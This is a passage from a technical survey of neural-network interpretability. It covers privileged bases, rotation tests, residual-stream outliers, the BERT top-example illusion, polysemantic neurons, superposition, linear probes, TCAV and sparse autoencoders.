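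The two methods use very different numbers of examples. A row of top images has about ten. Broden has more than 59,000 images, each with many positions, so the top 0.5 per cent comes to tens of thousands of patches. A rotated axis can have heads in its first ten patches and a mixture of other round things further down. So Szegedy and colleagues could be right that random directions often have coherent top images, while Zhou and colleagues are right that units match concepts better beyond the first few images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthetic images, also finds the two results compatible. It reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons, though this is an impression from experience, without figures.

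### Why a nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special

The rotation experiment shows that concepts line up with units but doesn't explain why training favours these axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the idea of a privileged basis. Suppose that a layer's activations pass only through matrices. We could then multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, and get a network that computes the same function in different coordinates. Nothing would distinguish the old axes from the new ones, so we would have no reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of them. The paper gives word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, as an example of a non-privileged basis.

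ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose the inputs to two neurons are z = (1, −1), and let Q be the 45-degree rotation with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. The result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the ReLU:

- If we rotate first, Qz = (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves this unchanged.
- If we apply ReLU first, we get (1, 0), and rotating this gives (0.71, 0.71).

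A later matrix can't remove the difference. Take a second input, z = (1, −5). Without the rotation, ReLU gives (1, 0), the same output as for (1, −1). With the rotation first, it gives (4.24, 0), three times the (1.41, 0) it gave for (1, −1). To undo the rotation, a matrix would have to turn both (1.41, 0) and (4.24, 0) into (1, 0), but any matrix that turns the first into (1, 0) turns the second into (3, 0).

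The only rotations or reflections Q that commute with ReLU, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result, are those that only reorder the neurons. We can show this by applying Q and ReLU in both orders to e_i, the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. ReLU leaves e_i unchanged, so the results agree only if Qe_i, the i-th column of Q, has no negative entries. The columns of Q are also orthogonal, and columns without negative entries can be orthogonal only if no two of them are non-zero in the same position. Since Q has as many columns as positions and each column has length 1, each column must consist of a single 1 and zeros.

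Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether training can overcome this obstacle. They took an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, randomly rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on upwards. Accuracy fell sharply, and the error was about as high as if the frozen layers had never been trained. This result is compatible with the 51.7 per cent that Zhou and colleagues obtained after a rotation, because they rotated the values after the nonlinearity and directly before a matrix, which could learn to undo the rotation.

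A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. The cat-and-car unit, for example, responds to two concepts even though its layer uses ReLU. Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing forces: the nonlinearity pushes concepts to line up with single neurons, and superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, pushes them out of alignment.

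Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that under some conditions the task determines the neurons. Suppose that, in two successive layers, the inputs to one ReLU network's neurons are a linear function (plus a constant) of the inputs to another's. The output of a ReLU neuron has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a reversible linear map can't remove a kink. The kinks of the two networks must therefore coincide, so each neuron in one matches a single neuron in the other, apart from a scaling factor.

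The proof covers only the neurons that the task uses, meaning those whose input crosses zero on the data and whose output affects the next layer. If a network of this design needs at least m such neurons in a layer of d to solve the task, at least m of the layer's d neurons must match. A hard task needs many neurons, so it leaves little freedom in the choice of axes.

Experiments on trained vision networks support a weaker version of this picture. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) finds that the axes of networks with different random starting weights, architectures and training images match better than chance. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across artificial networks and between these networks and brains. Brown and colleagues, however, found that the neurons of two separately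 trained networks were far from a one-to-one match. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly helped, and at most widths two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. These results are probably compatible, since neurons can match better than they would after a random rotation and still be far from a perfect match. A match also doesn't prove that a neuron has a clear meaning, because both networks could have a neuron that responds to the same odd mixture of cats and cars.

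### The residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer has coordinates too, but no nonlinearity acts on them one by one. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices without changing what the model computes. In theory, then, the stream's axes should be arbitrary, but in practice they are not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why.

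Elhage and colleagues started from Tim Dettmers's observation that a few coordinates of the stream in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the model represented a concept by a random direction in a stream of 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate would be only about 1/√1280, or 3 per cent, of the vector's length. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of this width, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer.

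They measured the effect by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme compared with the rest. For the coordinates r_i of one activation vector, with average r̄,

kurtosis = mean[(r_i − r̄)⁴] / (mean[(r_i − r̄)²])²

Along random directions, the coordinates would look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If only one of the 1,280 coordinates were nonzero, the kurtosis would be almost 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

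Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Normalisation.** The step that rescales the stream before each layer treats coordinates separately to a small extent. They trained a model with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. Rotating all the matrices of a finished model barely changed its predictions, which speaks against this.
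- **A need for special axes.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. Adam keeps separate statistics for every weight and scales each adjustment by them, so unlike plain gradient descent, it depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues did not test this directly, but Caples and Neuhaus (2024) did in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model with each method. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach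 the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a model of this size.

An axis can have extreme values without meaning anything in particular. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked at meaning more directly with a rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models. For each target, such as the grammaticality of a sentence or a coordinate of another model, they found the axis that correlated with it best on some of the data and measured the correlation on the rest. They compared the results for the original axes with those for randomly rotated axes and for the best rotation they could find by gradient ascent.

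The original axes did slightly but consistently better than random ones. When the target was another model, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. For linguistic targets, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses. Most of the advantage appeared during training. In a separate comparison of small models at different stages of training, the advantage was 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end.

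The best rotation did much better than the original axes on the linguistic targets and on other models. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well, so the advantage on those tasks didn't depend much on tailoring the rotation to each one. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical". They also suggest that a coordinate which receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons might get some of its meaning from them, though they haven't tested this. Their result is about the coordinates of the stream, so it doesn't show how well the MLP neurons themselves would do.

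### Limits of the rotation test

A unit that detects something recognisable but missing from Broden's labels counts as uninterpretable. The same applies to rotated axes, so the 80 per cent drop would mislead only if rotated axes detected unlabelled concepts more often than units do, and there is no obvious reason why they should. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later extended the list to 1,825 concepts, though it still covers only things that people have names for. They found units for 93 of these concepts among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a larger network.

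A high count also doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning, because a unit can count if it matches one concept well enough, even if it responds to others too. For example, Zhou and colleagues show a unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

The IoU also does not show that the network uses a concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by setting units to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The network clearly relies on these units, but showing that it relies on them more than on random directions would require removing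 random directions in the same way.

Random directions are a useful baseline, and researchers have since used them in language models, including BERT and the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied. But the baseline is weak, because a random direction mixes every neuron in the layer without regard to what any of them does. Neurons can easily be more interpretable than random directions and still be less interpretable than carefully chosen ones. De Varda and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that were more interpretable than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), people found learned directions clearer than neurons in experiments on two image networks.

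## Why can the strongest examples mislead?

Random directions are also useful for checking top-activating examples. If the ten strongest sentences look as meaningful for a random direction as for a neuron, the pattern in them may have little to do with the neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this similarity in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and examines the reasons for it.

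### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset that uses Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia in general and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they took the final layer's 768 numbers at the special token that opens every input, and called each coordinate a neuron.

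The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any one of these lists would support a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions would have nothing in common.

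To see how widespread this was, the researchers had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction, and others contained random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set.

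| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

When annotators found a pattern, it fitted about as many of the ten sentences for random directions (6.9 on average) as for neurons (6.8). Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

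The sample is small, and the average of 2.5 patterns probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues give 25 as the number of neurons, but it seems to be the number of lists, because the counts for the separate collections add up to 25.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector alone with high accuracy. The sentence furthest along a direction is therefore in a different place for each collection.

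Merging the collections would not fully solve this. For each neuron, the researchers compared the ranges of the top-ten activations from every pair of collections, and the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so a top ten merged from the two would contain only sentences from the first.

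Another cause is that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The last is that people tend to see patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. Sentences about historical events or fictional characters usually contain proper names, whether they activate neuron 221 or not. All nine of the neuron's sentences that appear in the paper contain one, so a reader looking for a pattern could propose "proper names" as its single meaning.

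The first two causes are enough to make the strongest examples for almost any direction look coherent. Suppose a model represents each sentence by two numbers, one from each neuron, and we have two collections of sentences, each made up of three tight groups of similar sentences. The table shows each group's score on the two neurons and on an arbitrary direction, with the highest score in each collection in bold.

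| Collection | Group | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Questions about songs | **3** | 1 | −1.8 |
| A | Questions about maths | 1 | **3** | 1.0 |
| A | Questions about cricket | −2 | 0 | **1.6** |
| B | Reports of battles | **2** | −2 | −2.8 |
| B | Census figures | −1 | **2** | **2.0** |
| B | Descriptions of plants | −2 | −1 | 1.0 |

Someone studying neuron 1 would call it a song neuron if they used collection A and a battle neuron if they used collection B. The arbitrary direction looks just as meaningful, because it appears to detect cricket in A and census figures in B. If we turn the direction through a full circle, the group that fills the top ten in A changes only three times. The top ten would mix two groups only near those three angles.

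The same argument works in any number of dimensions, because nearby vectors get similar scores on every direction, as they did with the handwritten digits. If at least nine similar sentences lie within a distance d of the top sentence, and every sentence outside this group scores more than d below the top sentence, then the whole top ten comes from one group, for any direction. A real collection has many more groups, so the highest-scoring groups will have similar scores more often than in the table, but the annotators' results suggest that the top examples still usually come from one group.

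### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- **Global concept:** there is a direction along which sentences with the concept become more and more common, from any starting point in activation space.
- **Dataset-level concept:** there is such a direction, but it works only in the region that one collection occupies.
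- **Local concept:** sentences with the concept lie close together, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

We can't tell from a top-ten list which of these we have found, because a tight group at the edge of a collection looks the same as the end of a gradual trend. To look for trends, the researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. In any single collection, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs rose or fell steadily across all five groups, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four collections, but that is still more than the 0.5 per cent we would expect if the collections were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, along with many more that hold only for one dataset.

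The tokens with steady trends along the most neurons were a quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are", which hardly anyone would think of when reading a list of top sentences. A global concept can also be invisible at the top because the direction combines several. If it combines ten, its top ten sentences might include one for each, and the list would look like a jumble.

The evidence that annotators were mostly seeing local concepts is weaker. If a pattern comes from a tight group, the top sentences should be about as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours in the full space. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the overlap between these two sets of distances, which averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. Both values are small, and the difference was significant overall but not in either Wikipedia collection alone. The result supports their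 explanation but doesn't show that tight groups account for most of the patterns.

The researchers also tested whether a few odd sentences caused the whole effect. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The illusion remained when they left out the most isolated 10 per cent.

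### What the BERT result leaves open

The word "neuron" is confusing here because Vijayakumar includes this experiment in a survey of work on feed-forward neurons, but Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the coordinates of the final layer's output. In theory, these coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. MLP hidden units have a privileged basis, so the finding that neurons and random directions looked equally good may not hold for them. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there too, but it also examined layer outputs rather than hidden units.

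The argument about tight groups works for any vector, including one that corresponds to a hidden unit, so the warning about datasets applies to all of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. If a description fits the results on each one, that is real evidence for it, because the groups with the strongest activations in unrelated datasets would seldom match by chance.

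### Below the top of the list

Even with a well-chosen dataset, the top examples are a tiny part of what a neuron responds to. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) points out that MILAN, an earlier method for image networks, describes a neuron from only the 15 images that activate it most strongly, or 0.03 per cent of a set of 50,000. The obvious remedy is to sort the inputs by activation and take examples from every level.

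If we divide inputs by activation level into groups of equal size, and the neuron is silent on nine inputs out of ten, nine of ten groups will contain only zeros. If the groups instead cover equal ranges of activation, the strong levels get their own groups, but the top group may contain only a few inputs. Oikarinen and Weng used eight equal ranges between zero and the maximum. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used a clustering program to find five ranges for each neuron.

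Sometimes the meaning only becomes more general as the activation falls. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one learned direction has top examples about nuclear weapons and weaker ones about international conflict in general. Another has top examples about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones include other uses of "shuttle" and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. The problem therefore affects learned directions as well as neurons. La Rosa and colleagues found the same tendency in image networks with ReLU, where weak activations correspond to general things such as buildings or sky and strong ones to more specific objects. They named this progressive specialisation. In such cases, a description of the top examples is roughly right but too narrow.

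In other cases a unit responds to completely different subjects at different activation levels, so someone who reads only the top examples misses whole meanings. Unit 136 in the image classifier ResNet-50 is most active on snow and skiing, but at lower levels it responds to dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng count these as two separate roles, though sled dogs may link them. La Rosa and colleagues describe a unit in another network, ResNet18, whose different activation ranges match windmills, closets and amusement parks.

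### Descriptions that cover more of a neuron

La Rosa and colleagues built on Network Dissection, the method that Zhou and colleagues used to count concepts. Mu and Andreas had already extended it by replacing single labels with short logical formulas, such as "cat OR dog", but they still considered only the top activations. La Rosa and colleagues searched for the best formula separately in each of the five ranges, counting only places where the activation fell within that range. Checking every formula would have been too slow, so they first estimated how well each one could score and skipped those whose best possible score was too low. This cut the average number of formulas to check per unit from 39,656 to 129.

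La Rosa and colleagues then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31 per cent when they looked only at the strongest activations. The comparison is also uneven, because five formulas of three concepts each give far more chances for something unrelated to appear than one formula does.

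Fifteen concepts per neuron are hard to keep in mind, which is one reason why Oikarinen and Weng prefer a weighted sum. They predict the activation on an image x as

s(x) = w_1·P(c_1 | x) + w_2·P(c_2 | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image. These probabilities come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. A program then chooses up to ten concepts and their weights to fit the neuron's activations on all images, including weak ones. For unit 136, the formula begins with 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds. A concept with a smaller weight raises the prediction less, so a single formula can put snow at the top of the range and something else lower down.

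For units in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations on new images. The best earlier method, which used only strong examples, reached 0.19. Descriptions of the whole range clearly predict that range better, but a correlation of 0.38 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) looks for several meanings per neuron in language models. Its method takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles of a neuron's activation, sorts them into five clusters by topic, and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI's earlier system had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave that neuron separate descriptions for quantities, personal experiences, and articles such as "a" before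 nouns.

To score a description, Kopf and colleagues generate texts that match it and measure how often these texts activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do. A useless description would score about 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. Much of this lead comes from choosing the best of five. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions of other neurons, the best of these still averaged 0.65. The average over all five of the neuron's own descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as for OpenAI's single ones. So at least one of the five is usually good, but it is less clear that the neuron has the other four meanings.

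This method also covers only the top 1 per cent. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that the remaining activations are more orderly than they look. They recorded the activations of individual coordinates on labelled texts, such as news about sport, business or technology. Each topic's activations formed a bell curve, and for the most active coordinates the curves overlapped little. They assigned each topic a range around its average, and to remove a topic they changed only the activations inside that range. Compared with switching off whole coordinates, this reduced the damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points.

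*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) concludes instead that the categories to which a neuron responds overlap across activation levels, though each level becomes more uniform as the activation rises. The two results may be easier to reconcile than they seem, because Haider and colleagues sorted text into only a few broad topics. An activation range that separates business from sport in news can still contain many other things in other kinds of text. The BERT study found the same problem at the top of the range rather than in the middle. Haider and colleagues' study and the BERT study both used coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP hidden units.

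A newer method avoids choosing examples in the first place. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from a neuron's input weights and compare them with the vectors for all the words in the model's vocabulary. A vector with a single clear meaning should match a few words very strongly and the rest hardly at all, which gives it a high kurtosis. The method proceeds as follows:

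1. Rotate the neuron's weight vector to raise its kurtosis over the vocabulary, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
2. Record the resulting direction and exclude the words that contributed most to it.
3. Repeat, up to 50 times, to find further directions.

A language model describes these directions and then combines the descriptions into a summary of the neuron. Finding the directions requires no text, but describing them still depends on a dataset because the model uses each direction's top examples as well as its words.

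Avrahamy and colleagues compared their summaries of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced from top examples. Another language model judged which description better explained a given text. The new summaries had their largest lead on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, winning 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. This fits the idea that descriptions from top examples get worse further down the list. But the 500th text is still near the very top of a large collection, so the comparison provides little evidence about truly weak activations.

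### Do weak activations matter?

One might reply that weak activations don't need a description, since an activation one tenth as strong adds only one tenth as much to the residual stream. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron in a way that reflects this view. The neuron's activations for two different concepts must both be large, and changing them must affect the model's behaviour on both. A neuron with one strong meaning and weak responses to many other things would not count as polysemantic.

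La Rosa and colleagues found some support for this reply. When they applied their method to untrained networks, it returned vague formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", so they took such formulas as a sign that a range of activations has no particular meaning. In trained ResNet18, 93 per cent of units had such a formula in their lowest range and 37 per cent in the next, but almost none did in the top three. In a layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, the meaningless range was usually the middle one, around zero. Only 5 per cent of units had a meaningless formula in the most negative range, the same as in the most positive. Activations near zero therefore seem to lack meaning, while strongly negative ones need a description as much as strongly positive ones do.

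In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) also object that weak activations lead to ambiguous descriptions. They study only units whose 99th-percentile activation is high compared with their median, and look for several meanings within the top 20 images. This gives clearer descriptions, but it can't reveal a role like unit 136's response to dogs if that role appears only in images ranked below the top 20.

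Oikarinen and Weng directly tested how much the different activation levels matter. They set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the unit most. The last column, calculated from their averages, compares the effect per image with that of an average image.

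| Images, by activation | Share of the unit's total effect | Effect per image (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| Top half | 77.5% | 1.5 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.45 |

An image in the top 100 matters about 17 times as much as one in the bottom half, so it makes sense to look at the strongest examples first. But the top 100 are so few that together they account for only 1.5 per cent of what the unit does.

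These figures probably overstate the importance of weak activations. The total counts every change as positive, so tiny changes in both directions add up over thousands of images even if they cancel out in practice. Oikarinen and Weng also ranked images by the unit's average activation over all positions. An image with one small bird in a corner can have a low average even though the unit is very active at the bird, so a strong activation would appear in the table as a weak one. Measuring each token separately avoids this second problem in language models. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, most of a neuron's influence came from the extremes of its range. Removing weak activations from a language model is a more direct way to test whether it needs them.

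## How are meaningful directions found, and are they clearer than neurons?

If a neuron responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, a longer description can list both, but the activation still mixes them. Another option is to look for two other directions in the same layer, one on which only snow scores highly and one on which only dogs do. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect that such directions exist.

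### More concepts than neurons

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more than n concepts anyway, by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and three concepts to represent. It can space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

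A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If an input contains several concepts, its activation vector is the sum of their directions. The next layer can read each concept by projecting the vector onto that concept's direction and applying ReLU.

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Scores on A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
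| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two scores of −0.5 in the first row are interference from A, since B and C are absent. ReLU removes this interference completely. When two concepts occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three occur together, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only for rare concepts. If each concept occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, only about 1 per cent of the inputs with at least one concept have more than one. If each occurs in half of all inputs, the figure is 57 per cent.

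With five concepts, 72 degrees apart, ReLU alone is no longer enough, because each concept gives its two neighbours a score of +0.31. The next layer has to subtract 0.31 before applying ReLU. This removes the interference, but it also removes any real instance of a concept whose score is below 0.31.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem, with five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five in a pentagon. Larger layers can fit far more concepts, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues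 caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase of superposition in the toy model, in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some concepts.

Neither neuron in the three-concept example stands for one concept. Neuron 2 is positive for B and negative for C. But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token, and a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one input, the network predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for two inputs, the network always guesses between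 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, and no direction separates them. Cammarata argued in 2026 that the field had misdiagnosed superposition more generally.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", and searched for neurons that respond to the whole compound but not to other pairs that share one of its words. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of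 that neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so its top examples would not have revealed that it responds to both phrases.

Three such neurons in the same layer activate on "social security". Each also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases seldom activate the other two neurons. The sum of the three activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, which makes the direction that weights the three neurons equally much clearer than any one of them. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because a token can complete only one of them at a time, so these concepts never occur together.

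Other concepts seem to have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for French text and one that responds to the keyword "return" only in Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. The team found most signs of superposition in the first quarter of the layers and most of these context neurons in the middle layers, so the case for studying directions instead of single neurons may differ between layers.

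A group of neurons can also outperform any single neuron even when there is no superposition. The concept "living female footballer" might need three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for football. Each would have a clear meaning, and replacing them with a single direction would lose information.

### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The simplest way to find a direction for a known concept is the **difference of means**. Take some inputs with the concept and some without, and subtract the average activation vectors:

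v = mean of h(x) with the concept − mean of h(x) without it

Dividing v by its length makes it a direction. Each coordinate of v measures how much one neuron's average activation changes with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues used the sizes of these changes to pick promising neurons.

A **linear probe** is a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present:

P(concept | x) = σ(⟨h(x), w⟩ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

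Training chooses the weights w and the number b to make the predictions as accurate as possible, and w gives the direction. Gurnee and colleagues used *sparse* probes, in which at most k weights can be nonzero. With k = 1, the probe uses the single best neuron, so comparing its accuracy with that of a probe with a larger k shows how much it helps to combine several neurons.

A **concept activation vector** adds a test of whether the network's output depends on the direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to tell examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from random images. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. They then asked what happens to the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", when the activations move slightly along v. If g(h) is the zebra score as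 a function of the activations, the answer is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim as ε → 0 of [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))]/ε = ⟨∇g(h(x)), v⟩

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards stripes raises the zebra score in 90 images out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. A TCAV score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence, and one near 0 means that moving towards the concept usually lowers the class score. Only the sign of S(x) matters, so a tiny positive effect in every image gives a TCAV score of 1.

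Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained each concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different random images. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. The links they found in two image classifiers included stripes with zebras, the colour red with fire engines, and huskies with dogsleds.

A direction that detects a concept well may still be the wrong direction for this test. Suppose neuron 1 measures stripes plus brightness, and neuron 2 measures brightness alone. To detect stripes, a classifier should subtract the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. But adding stripes to a picture changes only neuron 1, so if the striped and unstriped sets are equally bright, the difference of their means is (1, 0). Now suppose a class score equals minus neuron 2, so it doesn't depend on stripes. Its derivative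 along (1, 0) is correctly zero, but along the classifier's direction it is 0.71 for every image, which gives a TCAV score of 1. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this problem in two-dimensional examples and on artificial pictures of birds, and concludes that vectors from a standard classifier can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors can also be entangled with one another, or differ in their effects from layer to layer.

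With all three methods, the researcher names the concept before finding the direction, but the name can be wrong if the examples are badly chosen. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the examples that aren't politicians are random words, the probe may find a direction for people in general, since few random words name anyone. If all the examples are people's names, the probe can't distinguish a direction for politicians from one for politics. Looking at activating examples can help catch such mistakes. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which fits the intended concept.

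### Finding directions without labels

Labelled examples can only lead to concepts that someone thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, needs no labels. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns x into a longer list of numbers, f, and the second tries to rebuild x from them. Each column of W_d is a direction of length one, and the matching entry of f says how much of it to add. Researchers call such a direction, together with its entry in f, a feature. Training minimises the average of

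‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + …)

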